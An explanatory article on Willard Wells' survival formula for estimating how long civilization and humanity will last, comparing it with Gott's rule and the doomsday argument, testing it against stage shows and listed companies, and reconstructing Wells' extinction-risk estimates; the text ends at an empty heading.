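# Willard Wells' survival formula for estimating humanity's remaining lifespan

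## Predicting how long something will last from its age

Willard Wells' survival formula estimates how much longer technological civilization and the human species are likely to last. Wells, a physicist, published it in *Apocalypse When?* (2009). It is one of a few methods that predict how long something will last from little more than its age. The most similar is a rule that the Princeton astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published in 1993. Wells kept the form of Gott's rule but replaced the thing's age with the amount of danger it has already survived.

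Wells was fairly hopeful about the species. The book's last chapter, *Apocalypse how?*, opens with a probability of roughly 70% that humankind survives long enough to colonize the solar system, either as Homo sapiens or as conscious artificial creatures that people would regard as their descendants. He was gloomier about civilization. In a later essay, *The Case for Survival Colonies*, he put the current risk of its collapse at about 9% per decade. Collapse means the end of technological civilization with some humans left alive.

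### Wells and the problem he took on

Wells came to the subject late, after a career in applied physics. According to *Dr. Willard Wells*, a profile by the Lifeboat Foundation, which campaigns for the safe adoption of powerful technologies, he earned his doctorate in theoretical physics and mathematics at Caltech in 1959. He wrote his dissertation on masers, the microwave forerunners of lasers, under Richard Feynman. From 1957 to 1967 he worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where he founded the quantum electronics group and co-invented a mechanism for stopping a satellite's spin. He then worked on optics and fiber optics in industry for 27 years.

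Wells followed *Apocalypse When?* with a second book, *Prospects for Human Survival*, in which he tied his formulas to the pace of progress. The Live Forever Club's *Prospects for Human Survival* page lists the indicators he used for that pace, including gross world product, the number of science and engineering papers, and the production of electricity and selected minerals. The later book is more pessimistic; according to *Book Review* (2016), by a fellow member of the Lifeboat Foundation's advisory board, Wells argues that, mainly because of artificial intelligence, technological civilization has a half-life of only 20 to 50 years unless people intervene.

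Both books try to predict something nobody has data on. Wells remarked in his essay on survival colonies that checking a probability of human extinction would require survival statistics for extinct humanoid species throughout the galaxy. He described writers such as the astronomer Martin Rees and the philosopher John Leslie as working from the bottom up, studying the major hazards until they had an intuition for the risks and then making educated guesses. He distrusted any method that depends on a list of hazards, partly because the list will always have gaps. As an example of a hazard that planners would almost surely miss, he gave an industrial discharge that makes ocean plankton mutate into a variety whose vapors poison the air.

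Wells also rejected numerical simulation because he considered the future too unpredictable, according to *Apocalypse When?* (Popescu, 2009), a campus news report on a talk he gave in San Diego in October 2009. He wanted a top-down estimate that would cover hazards no one has thought of. But people cannot use such an estimate to work out which hazard to guard against.

### Hazard rate, survival probability and half-life

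The hazard rate of a thing is its chance of ending per unit of time, given that it has survived so far. Its survival probability is the chance that it will still exist a given time from now. Its half-life is the time from now until that probability falls to one half.

If a shop has a constant hazard rate of 1% a year, its probability of surviving for t years is e^(−0.01t). This is 90% for 10 years and 61% for 50 years. It falls to 50% at 69 years, which is the half-life, and to 25% at 138 years. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* applies the same expression to Homo sapiens, on the ground that a constant risk fits the fossil record of many groups of species well.

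If the hazard rate is known and constant, age doesn't help predict how long something will last. A shop has the same prospects in its eightieth year as on its opening day. Age becomes informative when the rate is unknown, because having lasted a long time is evidence that the rate is low. A shop with a hazard rate of 20% a year would have about one chance in nine million of reaching its eightieth birthday, so anyone who finds an 80-year-old shop can almost rule out that rate. Methods that predict from age all use this kind of evidence in some way, and they are most useful when there is no other evidence.

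### Gott's rule

Gott came up with his version while on holiday as a recent graduate. *A grim reckoning* (Gott, 1997) describes how he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and wondered how long it would last. He had no special knowledge of East–West relations, but he had not come to see the wall go up or come down, so he supposed that his visit fell at a random moment in its existence. That gave him a 50% chance of being in the middle half of the wall's life. At the start of that half, a quarter of the wall's life is over and its future is three times as long as its past; at the end, three quarters are over and its future is a third as long as its past. Gott told a friend that, with 50% likelihood, the wall's remaining life would be more than two and two-thirds years but less than 24. It came down twenty years later.

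The general rule is that a thing of age A survives a further period F with probability

P(survive F | age A) = A / (A + F).

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, writes the probability of survival as 1/(1 + Y), where Y is the further period divided by the present age. The two forms are equivalent. Under Gott's rule, a thing has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has, so its half-life equals its age.

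Gott preferred 95% confidence to 50% for published predictions. The reasoning is the same as for the Berlin Wall, but with 2.5%, or one fortieth, cut off each end of the lifetime. If one fortieth of the lifetime is over, 39 fortieths remain, so the future is 39 times as long as the past. If 39 fortieths are over, the future is one thirty-ninth as long as the past. The 95% range for the remaining lifetime therefore runs from A/39 to 39A. Gott has since tested this range on Broadway shows and world leaders, among other things.

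*Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007) uses an age of 200,000 years for the human species. Dividing by 39 gives about 5,100 years, and multiplying by 39 gives 7.8 million years. The table gives the points in between. Its last column, added for comparison, shows what a constant hazard rate would give if the half-life were also 200,000 years.

| Further time | Multiple of present age | Survival probability, Gott's rule | Survival probability, constant hazard rate |
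|---|---|---|---|
| 5,100 years | 1/39 | 97.5% | 98% |
| 67,000 years | 1/3 | 75% | 79% |
| 200,000 years | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 600,000 years | 3 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 1.8 million years | 9 | 10% | 0.2% |
| 7.8 million years | 39 | 2.5% | about 2 in a trillion |

The columns barely differ for the near future but differ enormously for the far future, because Gott's rule implies a hazard rate that falls as the thing gets older. The rate for a thing of age A is 1/A per year, which is one in 200,000 per year for humanity today and half that after another 200,000 years.

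Gott drew some support from the fossil record. Mammal species last two million years on average, and if humans were a random mammal species, the 95% range for their future would be 50,000 to 7.4 million years, close to the range he had obtained from age alone. This agreement offers limited reassurance, because no species in that record could build a weapon or engineer a virus. Gott wrote that humans face the usual causes of extinction "plus those we provide ourselves," but his estimate does not account for these self-made dangers because it depends only on the age of the species.

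He would not use the rule at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests come specifically to see it begin. He also agreed that good statistics on completed lifetimes give better predictions where they exist, as they do for individual people.

### Counting births instead of years

The doomsday argument applies similar reasoning to births. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter proposed it first, and Leslie became its best-known defender. Gott illustrates it with two urns, adapted from an example of Leslie's. One urn holds balls numbered 1 to 10 and the other holds balls numbered 1 to 1,000. Someone picks an urn at random, draws a ball and finds the number 7. That draw had a chance of 1/10 from the small urn and 1/1,000 from the large one, so the odds are now 100 to 1 that the urn is the small one. In the doomsday argument, the number on the ball is a person's birth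 rank, their place in the sequence of all human births. About 117 billion people have been born so far. If there will be many trillions of births in all, anyone alive now has a surprisingly low rank, and a short human future makes that rank less surprising. Leslie's version works with any prior, meaning whatever probabilities a person gave to short and long futures before considering their birth rank. Taking the rank into account shifts those probabilities toward short futures. Critics object most to the self-sampling assumption, which is that a person may reason as though they were a random draw from all humans who will ever live.

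Measuring humanity's age in births instead of years gives a much shorter forecast. Scientific American's *Can math predict the end of humanity?* repeats Gott's middle-half calculation for the Berlin Wall, replacing the wall's age of eight years with the 117 billion human births so far. At the current rate of 132 million births a year, this gives a 50% chance that the last human will be born between 295 and 2,659 years from now. Gott's rule applied to years gives a 50% range of about 67,000 to 600,000 years. Births have averaged 585,000 a year over humanity's 200,000 years, and the second range is about 226 times longer because today's birth rate is 226 times that average.

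Choosing which of the two to count requires a view about what is random, or about what causes a species to die out, because the idea of a random position doesn't settle the choice.

### Wells' complaint about calendar age

Wells thought years were the wrong thing to count. According to Popescu, he told his San Diego audience, "Starting about 1950, our world changed forever." World population had more than doubled since then and technology had surged. He argued that advances in genetic engineering and robotics would soon enable humanity to extinguish itself.

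Applying Gott's rule to humanity means assuming that the present is an ordinary moment in the lifespan of a species that is now 200,000 years old. The rule then gives a probability of about 0.05% that humanity ends within the next hundred years. It would have given almost the same figure in the year 1000, when nobody could have ended the species on purpose or by accident. The figure is very slightly lower now because the species is a thousand years older. The rule does not account for any danger that nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens have added since then.

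In 1997 Gott addressed a related concern, that space travel, genetic engineering and computers might put the present generation in a special position and improve its chances. He replied that most people are born when the population is high, and that because people make the discoveries, living in a century full of them is unsurprising. He added that a discovery that guaranteed a billion-year future would be followed by a billion years of observers, so anyone who believes in such a discovery has to explain why they are not one of those later observers. This is a fair reply to people who expect technology to prolong the human future, but it does not apply to Wells, who expected new technologies to shorten it and so has no such observers to account for. The first half of the reply even supports Wells, since a person who is likely to live in a crowded century is not living at a random date.

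Caves, a physicist and persistent critic of Gott, argues for a related restriction on different grounds. He holds that the rule suits only phenomena with no identifiable time scales. A sharp rise in danger over a few decades looks very much like such a time scale.

If the clock starts in 1950, Gott's rule predicts how long the dangerous era will last, not how long humanity will survive. The era was 59 years old when Wells' book came out, so the rule would have given it a 37% chance of lasting another century. But it could end either because humanity destroys itself or because it brings the dangers under control. Starting in 1950 also ignores humanity's earlier survival, which is evidence about the risks from asteroids, volcanoes and disease.

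Wells' remedy was to replace age in the formula with a running total of danger faced, which he called cumulative risk, or "cum-risk." A year of high danger adds more to the total than a quiet one. Springer, his publisher, advertised the book as showing "what is wrong with the existing Doomsday argument and how to fix it," and credited him with choosing the proper random variable and reference class, the set from which the observer is treated as a random draw. Gott's rule needs only a thing's age, which is usually easy to look up, but Wells had to judge how fast the danger has grown. He inferred this from the growth of technology, industry and population, and his forecast depends on that judgment.

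The book has 212 pages, well over a quarter of them appendices. After an introduction, the first chapter develops the formula from hazard rates and from the principle of indifference, and ends with cumulative risk. Chapter 2 covers Bayesian theory and the survival records of business firms and stage productions. Chapter 3, "Double jeopardy," extends the formula to things that face two kinds of cumulative risk at once. Wells applies the result to civilization and to the human species in chapter 4. He doesn't discuss particular scenarios for extinction until chapter 5, which also covers natural hazards that he considers overrated and the design of a survival habitat. The fourteen appendices contain the longer derivations, the lists of stage productions and the extinction rates of prehistoric groups of species.

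## The survival formula: four derivations and two tests

Wells argued that four lines of reasoning lead to the formula in Gott's rule, A/(A + F). Three are mathematical derivations, which start from uncertainty about hazard rates, an observer who arrives at a random moment, and Bayes' theorem. The fourth uses the survival records of business firms and stage shows. Their agreement is weaker evidence for the formula than it would be if the four were independent, because the three derivations rest on nearly the same assumption. Survival records of this kind are also a weaker test than they look.

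The algebra below is a reconstruction from descriptions of Wells' arguments and may differ in detail from his own, which is in the first two chapters and Appendices A to D of *Apocalypse When?*.

### An unknown hazard rate

Suppose a thing has a constant but unknown hazard rate h, so its chance of reaching age A is e^(−hA). Suppose also that a forecaster starts with a flat prior, meaning that every value of h seems equally likely. Once the thing has reached age A, the forecaster applies Bayes' theorem by multiplying the prior by e^(−hA) and rescaling so that the total probability is one. The new probability density for h is A e^(−hA).

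High rates are now improbable, and the average rate is 1/A. For any particular h, the chance of surviving a further F is e^(−hF). Averaging this over all values of h, from zero to infinity, gives

∫ e^(−hF) · A e^(−hA) dh = A / (A + F).

Averaging over the possible failure rates gives a higher chance of survival than using the average rate alone. For a 50-year-old firm, the average rate is 2% a year. If the forecaster knew that 2% was the true rate, the firm would have a 37% chance of lasting another 50 years. The formula gives 50% because the true rate might be well below 2%, and low rates raise the estimated chance of long-run survival more than high rates reduce it.

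The hazard rate in Gott's rule can therefore fall as a firm ages even though each possible rate is constant, because only the forecaster's estimate changes.

### A random arrival

Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, or principle of indifference, assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favor any of them. Wells applied it to an observer who arrives at a random time during a thing's lifetime. If the thing's age is then A and its total lifetime is T, the elapsed fraction, A/T, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.

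The thing survives a further time F only if T is greater than A + F, which means the elapsed fraction is less than A/(A + F). Assuming the elapsed fraction is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability of survival is A/(A + F).

This is Gott's reasoning at the Berlin Wall, extended to every confidence level. It skips a step, so it appears to need no prior. The elapsed fraction is evenly distributed before the observer learns the thing's age. Once the observer knows that the age is, say, 50 years, the probabilities depend on how common lifetimes of 60, 100 or 1,000 years are among things of that kind.

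### Bayes' theorem with a vague prior

The Bayesian derivation supplies that step by giving T a prior proportional to 1/T. Under this prior, a lifetime between 1 and 10 years is as likely as one between 10 and 100 years, or between 100 and 1,000, so the forecaster favors no order of magnitude.

If the observer arrives at random, every age up to T is equally likely, so the probability density for finding age A is 1/T. It is zero if T is less than A. Multiplying by the prior gives 1/T², and rescaling gives A/T² for all T above A. The probability that T exceeds A + F is then A/(A + F).

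Gott illustrates the same calculation with a problem from the statistician Harold Jeffreys. A traveler in an unfamiliar town sees a tram numbered 100 and assumes that the trams are numbered consecutively from 1. With the 1/n prior for the number of trams, there is a 50% chance that the town has at least 200 and a 10% chance that it has at least 1,000.

The probabilities in the 1/T prior add up to infinity instead of one. Buch objected to this in a letter to *Nature*. Gott replied that the probabilities do add up to one after the evidence is taken into account, and Caves, who disagreed with Gott about most things, agreed with him about this.

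### How far the derivations are independent

Each prior for the hazard rate h implies a prior for the total lifetime T, so we can compare the hazard-rate and Bayesian derivations directly. A flat prior for h implies a prior of 1/T² for T, and a prior of 1/h implies a prior of 1/T.

| Prior for hazard rate | Same prior, stated for total lifetime | Evidence | Chance of surviving a further F |
|---|---|---|---|
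| Flat | 1/T² | The thing has survived to age A | A/(A + F) |
| 1/h | 1/T | The thing has survived to age A | No forecast |
| 1/h | 1/T | An observer arriving at random during its life found it at age A | A/(A + F) |
| Flat | 1/T² | An observer arriving at random during its life found it at age A | [A/(A + F)]² |

With a prior of 1/h and survival as the only evidence, the probabilities add up to infinity even after the update, because the prior puts too much weight on rates near zero. The forecaster can get a forecast by ruling out rates below some minimum, but the forecast then depends on that minimum. If the lowest allowed rate is one in a thousand per year, a 50-year-old firm has a 74% chance of surviving another 50 years. If it is one in a million, the chance is 93%, and it approaches 100% as the minimum approaches zero.

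Random arrival makes the 1/h prior usable. An observer who arrives at random during the life of something with hazard rate h finds it at age A with probability density h e^(−hA). The h in this density cancels the 1/h in the prior and leaves a flat prior, so the Bayesian derivation becomes the hazard-rate derivation. But combining random arrival with a prior that is already flat gives a 50-year-old firm only a 25% chance of surviving another 50 years.

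All of these are special cases of one result, that a prior proportional to h^(k−1), with survival as the only evidence, gives a survival probability of [A/(A + F)]^k. Anyone who knows the age and nothing else about the time scale must arrive at a formula of this form, because the probability can depend only on the ratio of F to A, and today's forecast must be consistent with one made later if the thing still exists. Ignorance alone doesn't determine the exponent k. All three derivations give k = 1 only because of the prior or arrival assumption each one uses, and they are closer to one argument than three.

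Setting k = 1 also makes the mean remaining lifetime infinite, even though a 50-year-old firm has only an even chance of lasting another 50 years. The mean is the area under the survival curve. Out to a horizon H, that area is A ln(1 + H/A), which grows without limit as H increases. For the firm, it is about 150 years if the horizon is 1,000 years and about 500 years if the horizon is a million years. With k = 2, the firm's mean would be exactly 50 years. Wells gave the subject its own appendix. Forecasts from the formula have to be half-lives or probabilities, because an average would depend entirely on extremely long and improbable futures.

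### Caves' critique and Wells' reply

Caves argued in 2000 that Gott had misunderstood what it means to arrive at random. Someone who arrives at a truly random moment in history will probably find that a given phenomenon hasn't begun yet or is already over. Long-lived phenomena take up more of history, so finding one in progress is evidence that it lasts a long time. This multiplies the probability of each possible lifetime T by T. Learning the phenomenon's age then multiplies it by 1/T, and the two effects cancel.

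The observer keeps their prior expectations, minus the lifetimes shorter than the current age A. On this analysis, Gott should have kept his existing expectations about how long the Berlin Wall would last and ruled out lifetimes under eight years. Caves agreed that an observer who finds something in progress and doesn't know its age should treat its past and future alike. But a forecast needs the age, and an observer who knows it is no longer at a random point in the thing's lifetime.

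So A/(A + F) is the right forecast only for someone whose prior for the total lifetime is 1/T². Caves showed that this prior suits a person who knows the thing is in progress but can't identify a time scale for its past or future. Such cases may be uncommon. Caves imagined meeting a woman at her 50th birthday party, for whom Gott's rule gives a one-in-three chance of living past 150. He argued that human institutions have a less obvious time scale of about 30 years, because their managers and loyal supporters change with each generation.

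Gott answered that the cancellation happens when the prior comes from data, but not when it is a vague 1/T prior. If Caves' 1/T² prior applies before the observer finds the thing in progress, then finding it in progress turns that prior into 1/T, the prior Gott starts with. Both men reach the same formula for a person who knows nothing about the time scale, but they disagree about how often anyone is that ignorant.

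Wells replied to critics of this kind that his formula is the best available prediction when one doesn't know the law that governs a process. This seems too generous to the formula, because a rough idea of how long people live is enough to reject the forecast for the 50-year-old woman, even without a law of human aging. The reply works better if "law" includes any known time scale, but then Wells is accepting Caves' condition. Even then, calling the formula the best prediction assumes that k = 1.

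### Firms, stage shows and Gott's Broadway test

Survival records could in principle settle the exponent. Wells used business firms and stage productions, which the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* page calls "microcosms." According to Popescu, he thought them comparable to humanity because none of the three has a finite lifespan and the members of each can keep it going after individuals die. Jake Whitehill, a graduate student in the audience, objected that millions of other data sets would have invalidated the conclusion. He had a point, since light bulbs and people would both fail the test. Wells could have answered that light bulbs and people are known to wear out, which tells a forecaster something about the governing law, but the test would then cover only things that someone had judged suitable in advance.

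An appendix of *Apocalypse When?* lists stage productions that were running on specified dates. Gott had collected the same kind of sample on May 27, 1993, the day his paper on the rule came out. He found 44 Broadway and off-Broadway plays and musicals in the *New Yorker* and called each theater to ask how long its show had been open. By 2007, 40 of the 44 had closed, all within his 95% ranges, and the other four had outlasted their lower limits. The table shows five of his examples, with the ranges calculated from his rule.

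| Show | Days open on May 27, 1993 | 95% range for remaining days | Actual remaining days |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Marisol* | 7 | 0.2 to 273 | 10 |
| *Kiss of the Spider Woman* | 24 | 0.6 to 936 | 765 |
| *Oleanna* | 226 | 6 to 8,814 | 234 |
| *Miss Saigon* | 777 | 20 to 30,303 | 2,803 |
| *Cats* | 3,885 | 100 to 151,515 | 2,663 |

The ranges are so wide that outcomes are unlikely to fall outside them. Gott's forecast for *Cats* would have been right if the show had closed at any time between September 1993 and 2408. Caves made this complaint about Gott's forecast for the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993 and had a 95% range of about 3 to 4,800 further years. Anyone could have written down such a range without analysis. Caves thought critics should look instead at the high probabilities the rule gives to very long futures, such as a one-in-ten chance that *Nature* continues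 for more than another 1,107 years.

The success of Gott's larger test, on the 313 world leaders in power on the same day, is harder to attribute to wide prediction ranges. He counted 295 successes and 17 failures, with one case undecided, for a success rate of 94.55%, almost exactly the predicted 95%.

But even a perfect score would not show that age predicts remaining lifetime. Suppose that every show has the same constant hazard rate, so that its age doesn't help predict how long it will last, and that new shows open at a steady pace. On any given night, the time a show has been open and the time it has left are then independent draws from the same distribution. The chance that the second is more than Y times the first is 1/(1 + Y), as under Gott's rule, and 95% of shows fall within Gott's range. Caves' analysis implies that this holds for any distribution of lifetimes, so long as the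 observer arrives at random and counts everything in progress. Gott's success therefore shows that May 27, 1993 was a typical day for theaters and governments. If Wells pooled his shows in the same way, his results would have agreed with the formula for the same reason.

A better test would sort the sample by age and check whether the old shows last longer than the young ones. Gott was reluctant to have his rule judged this way. When Caves proposed testing it on 24 dogs belonging to members of his department, Gott predicted that it would succeed for at least 22 of them, but said nobody should apply it to only the youngest or only the oldest dogs, because those are special by definition. Yet to forecast how long one particular thing of known age will last, the rule has to work at that age, not just on average over all ages.

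For politicians, there is some evidence that the hazard rate falls with age. Gott cites a study of 2,256 leaders by Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle, who found that time already spent in power was the most reliable predictor of how much longer a leader would last. This doesn't establish that the rate falls as 1/A.

### A half-life of ten years for listed companies

Business firms offer a much larger test. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies from 1950 to 2009. They found that the hazard rate was roughly constant whatever the company's age, with a half-life of about ten years in every sector. They measured age from a company's first appearance in a database of sales reports, not from its founding.

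Gott's rule does badly against this record at both ends of the age range. The table compares the chances of surviving another ten years.

| Company's age | Gott's rule | Constant hazard, ten-year half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 17% | 50% |
| 10 years | 50% | 50% |
| 50 years | 83% | 50% |

The gap grows over longer periods. Gott's rule gives a 50-year-old company a 50% chance of lasting another 50 years, while a ten-year half-life gives it about 3%, because 50 years is five half-lives. In a pooled sample, the rule would underestimate how long young companies last and overestimate how long old ones do. These errors would offset each other, and about 95% of companies would still fall within Gott's range.

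The 3% figure is probably too low. Daepp and colleagues got a half-life of about seven years when they counted only companies that both appeared and disappeared within the period. When they included companies that were still alive at the end, they estimated a hazard rate of 5.8% a year, which corresponds to a half-life of 12 years and raises the 3% to between 5% and 6%. Their curves also departed from a constant hazard rate for the longest-lived companies, and they suspected that more companies last an extremely long time than a constant rate would allow. Very old companies may therefore have better prospects than the average suggests, which slightly supports Wells and Gott.

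The definition of a company's end also matters. Mergers and acquisitions caused 45% of the disappearances, while bankruptcy and liquidation together caused only 8%. An acquired business may carry on much as before, so the study is a better measure of how long companies stay independent and listed than of how long they stay in business.

Other kinds of firm behave differently. Daepp and colleagues cite earlier research which found that American manufacturing plants and Irish and Argentinian newspapers were most likely to fail when young, which is the pattern the formula requires. West German businesses, however, had some protection just after their founding, perhaps because they were still living off their starting capital. How well the formula fits "business firms" therefore depends a good deal on which firms one picks.

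For listed companies, a forecaster can use the measured hazard rate instead of the formula. Wells had no such measurement for technological civilizations or for species that can destroy themselves, so his forecasts for humanity depend much more on the prior.

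## Applying the formula to civilization and the human species

Wells applied his formula to civilization and the human species by using risk exposure instead of age. He estimated a half-life of about a century for civilization and odds of about 7 to 3 that the species will survive in the long run.

### Replacing age with exposure

Ships mostly sink at sea, so the number of ocean crossings a ship has made is a better measure of the danger it has survived than its age. If a ship has made 20 crossings in 40 years, Gott's rule applied to crossings gives it an even chance of completing 20 more. If its new owner plans ten crossings a year, those 20 will take only two years, whereas the rule applied to the ship's age would give it an even chance of lasting another 40 years.

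The algebra is the same as for an unknown hazard rate. Suppose the hazard rate at time t is λm(t), where m(t) is some measure of dangerous activity and λ is an unknown constant. If M is the total of m over the past, the chance of having survived until now is e^(−λM). This is the earlier expression with M in place of age, so a flat prior for λ gives

P(survive further exposure N | past exposure M) = M / (M + N).

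The substitution works only if the danger is proportional to the measure. If each unit of activity becomes more dangerous over time, for example because the same laboratory budget buys more powerful tools, an estimate based on past exposure will make the next unit seem safer than it is.

Wells expressed his results in people-centuries. One people-century is one person living for a hundred years, or a hundred people living for one year; he compared the unit to the man-hour. The present population of about 8.3 billion adds 83 million people-centuries every year. In the year 1000, with perhaps 300 million people alive, a year added about 3 million, so one year now counts for as much as roughly 28 years did then. The measure is similar to counting births, except that someone who lives to 80 counts for twice as much as someone who dies at 40.

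To convert exposure back into years, a forecaster has to project future exposure, and the result depends heavily on that projection. The following calculation is a reconstruction, not Wells' own. Suppose exposure has always grown by a fraction g per year and continues to do so. After t more years, the running total will be e^(gt) times its current value, so the probability of survival is e^(−gt) and the hazard rate is constant at g. Under Gott's rule the hazard rate falls over time, but here the growing danger exactly offsets the reassurance of having survived longer.

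In that case, the half-life is the time exposure takes to double, which is 69 years if exposure grows by 1% a year and 23 years if it grows by 3%. The half-life of 20 to 50 years in Wells' later book would correspond to annual growth between 1.4% and 3.5%. If annual exposure stopped growing today, the half-life would lengthen to 100 years in the 1% case and 33 years in the 3% case.

### Natural and man-made dangers

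A single measure can't cover every danger, because natural hazards such as asteroids accumulate with calendar time, while man-made ones accumulate with technology and population. Popescu reports that Wells, in his San Diego talk, based his method on both types of hazard. Wells's "double jeopardy" formula is for cases where risk accumulates in two ways, and he devoted an appendix to stage productions with two cum-risks.

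The simplest way to combine two exposures is to calculate a survival probability for each and multiply them. With past exposures M₁ and M₂ and future exposures N₁ and N₂, this gives

P = [M₁/(M₁ + N₁)] × [M₂/(M₂ + N₂)].

This is a reconstruction of the general problem, and Wells' formula may combine the exposures differently. Multiplying the survival probabilities is reasonable if the hazards are independent and the forecaster is equally ignorant about each. But when the exposures grow together, the forecast depends on how many hazards the forecaster counts. Suppose a 50-year-old firm could fail through fraud or competition, and exposure to both grows with calendar time. Treating them as one hazard gives the firm a 50% chance of surviving another 50 years, while treating them as two gives it 25%. With ten separate causes of failure, the chance would be about one in a thousand.

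The lower forecasts come from the priors, since nothing about the firm has changed. A flat prior for each of two hazard rates makes a high combined rate more likely than a low one, and produces the squared version of Gott's rule. Anyone who uses several exposures must therefore decide how much weight to give each one. Wells had an appendix on statistical weights for types of hazard, so his calculation also involves this choice. This weakens his claim to have avoided depending on a list of hazards, since he still had to sort them into types.

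Wells estimated the risk of extinction from natural hazards alone at about 1 in 740 per century. His formula gives the current hazard rate as one divided by the exposure survived. He measured that exposure from the eruption of Toba, a volcano in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago, or 740 centuries.

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* calculates how likely humanity's long survival would have been at various constant extinction rates. It rules out rates above 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ per year, or about 1 in 14,500. At that rate, a species would have had roughly one chance in a million of lasting 200,000 years. Wells' figure is equivalent to 1 in 74,000 per year, about a fifth of that limit.

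Wells' rate still looks a little high. Applying the paper's method to it gives a species only a 7% chance of lasting 200,000 years. Wells would have got a lower rate, about 1 in 2,000 per century, by counting the whole history of Homo sapiens. Starting at the Toba eruption leaves out the evidence from the first 126,000 years. It also leaves out humans' survival of the eruption itself, which is some of the better evidence that they can withstand a natural disaster.

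The difference hardly affects his forecasts. The Lifeboat Foundation's account of his work calls entirely natural hazards "practically negligible" beside man-made ones. He estimates that the current risk of extinction from all causes is more than 200 times the natural risk.

### The estimates

Wells gave slightly different figures in different places. The table shows the main ones.

| Quantity | Estimate | Where Wells gave it |
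|---|---|---|
| Current risk of collapse | About 9% per decade | Essay on survival colonies |
| Current risk of extinction | About a third as large, so 3% per decade | Essay on survival colonies |
| Half-life | 8.6 billion people-centuries | 2009 talk |
| Half-life | About 9 billion people-centuries | Essay on survival colonies |
| Long-term survival of the species | About 70% | 2009 book and talk |
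| Long-term survival of the species | 75% | Essay on survival colonies |

Accounts of the book differ on what the half-life refers to. Popescu and *Book Review* both apply it to the human species, while an unpublished 2013 draft of a Wikipedia article on the book applies it to civilization. The draft is right, because Wells wrote of "the half-life of civilization." The other reading also contradicts his forecast that the species has a 70% chance of surviving indefinitely. A species with that chance would have no half-life, because its survival probability would never fall to one half.

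Wells was vague about what "long-term" meant. He told his audience in San Diego that it meant many centuries. In the essay it meant perhaps a couple of centuries, after which he thought the assumptions behind his formula might no longer apply. But he also meant it to cover colonizing the solar system, which seems hard to do in two hundred years.

Wells thought his simplifying assumptions probably made his numbers wrong by a factor of two or three. If they are off by a factor of three in either direction, civilization's half-life could be anywhere from 33 to 300 years, and the species' 25% chance of extinction could be anywhere from 8% to 75%. The gloomy forecast for civilization is fairly robust to errors of this size, but the hopeful one for the species is not.

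### Checking the numbers against one another

The calculations here are reconstructions that use the simple formula, M/(M + N), and not Wells' full method.

A 9% risk over the next decade means that M/(M + N) is 0.91 when N is ten years of exposure. M is then about 101 years, so the half-life at steady exposure is about a century. The figure in people-centuries agrees if the population averages 9 billion, since 9 billion people live 9 billion people-centuries in a century. With the 6.8 billion people alive in 2009 and the talk's half-life of 8.6 billion people-centuries, the risk for a decade is 7%.

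The source of the 9 billion figure is harder to identify. In the simple formula, the half-life equals the past exposure, so a half-life of 9 billion people-centuries requires 9 billion people-centuries of past survival. By common estimates of past population, the period from 1950 to 2009 accounts for only about 2.7 billion. Reaching 9 billion requires counting back more than a thousand years.

Wells can't have got his half-life just by counting people since 1950, which would have given about 35 years. His weights and his other measures of exposure must account for the difference. The difference matters because he argued that 1950 changed everything. Surviving a century in medieval Europe is little evidence of how civilization would fare against engineered viruses, yet the more the calculation counts such centuries, the safer civilization appears.

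The forecast for the species depends on what happens after civilization ends. If collapse permanently removes the danger of extinction and the two risks keep their present ratio, the chance of eventual extinction is the extinction risk's share of the total risk. This is because civilization must eventually end through either collapse or extinction, as M/(M + N) falls toward zero as N grows. If the 9% covers collapse alone, the total risk is 12% per decade and extinction's share is 3/12, or 25%. If the 9% includes extinction, the share is 3/9, or 33%.

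The essay's 25% matches the first reading, but the rest of Wells' numbers fit the second better. A total risk of 12% per decade would give civilization a half-life of only 73 years. Wells also wrote that his results agree with a 19% chance of extinction over the next century if the population averages 10 billion. With a half-life of 9 billion people-centuries, the second reading gives 18% and the first gives 13%. A 33% chance of extinction leaves a 67% chance of survival, close to the 70% implied by his odds of 7 to 3.

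The table follows the second reading, with a half-life of one century and steady exposure. Rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Time from now | Civilization has lasted | Civilization has collapsed, species survives | Species is extinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| 2 centuries | 33% | 44% | 22% |
| 5 centuries | 17% | 56% | 28% |
| No limit | 0% | 67% | 33% |

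So in the long run, all of the species' chance of survival comes from futures in which civilization collapses.

### Would collapse protect the species?

Wells accepted this implication. He told the San Diego audience that a cataclysm might be doomsday for four billion people but "will probably rescue our species from extinction," because it would destroy the technology people could use to wipe themselves out. In the essay he added that the survivors would rebuild, "wiser for the experience."

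The idea that a collapse would leave survivors has some merit. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) points out that to end the species, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, across all the environments in which people live, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to learn about the threat and respond in time. Many disasters could bring down power grids and governments without meeting all these conditions.

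Wells' estimate of natural risk also partly supports him. If survivors faced only a 1 in 740 risk per century, a thousand years without advanced technology would carry an added extinction risk of just over 1%. But that rate describes people who were already living by hunting and gathering when Toba erupted. Most people today have never grown or caught their own food. A few scattered groups would also be much easier to wipe out than a population of millions.

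A weakness in Wells' argument is that collapse and extinction are likely to have the same causes. An engineered virus that kills enough people to end civilization might go on to kill the rest. The collapse of laboratories would not stop the virus, and it might end work on a vaccine. Nuclear warheads and stored pathogens could also outlast the institutions that guard them. The argument applies best to a collapse that comes early and has a comparatively mild cause, such as a financial or agricultural failure, before anyone has built a weapon that could kill everyone.

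Even then, the protection lasts only until people rebuild. If every new civilization had the same one-in-three chance of ending in extinction, the species would have a 67% chance of surviving the first, 44% of surviving the first two and 30% of surviving three. Wells' 70% is therefore roughly the chance of surviving one. To apply it to the colonization of the solar system, he must assume that the survivors would recover advanced technology and then manage it much better than their ancestors did. The experience of a collapse might teach them to, but it might also leave them poorer, with less accessible coal and oil, and with rivals who remember how useful weapons are in war.

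### What Wells recommended

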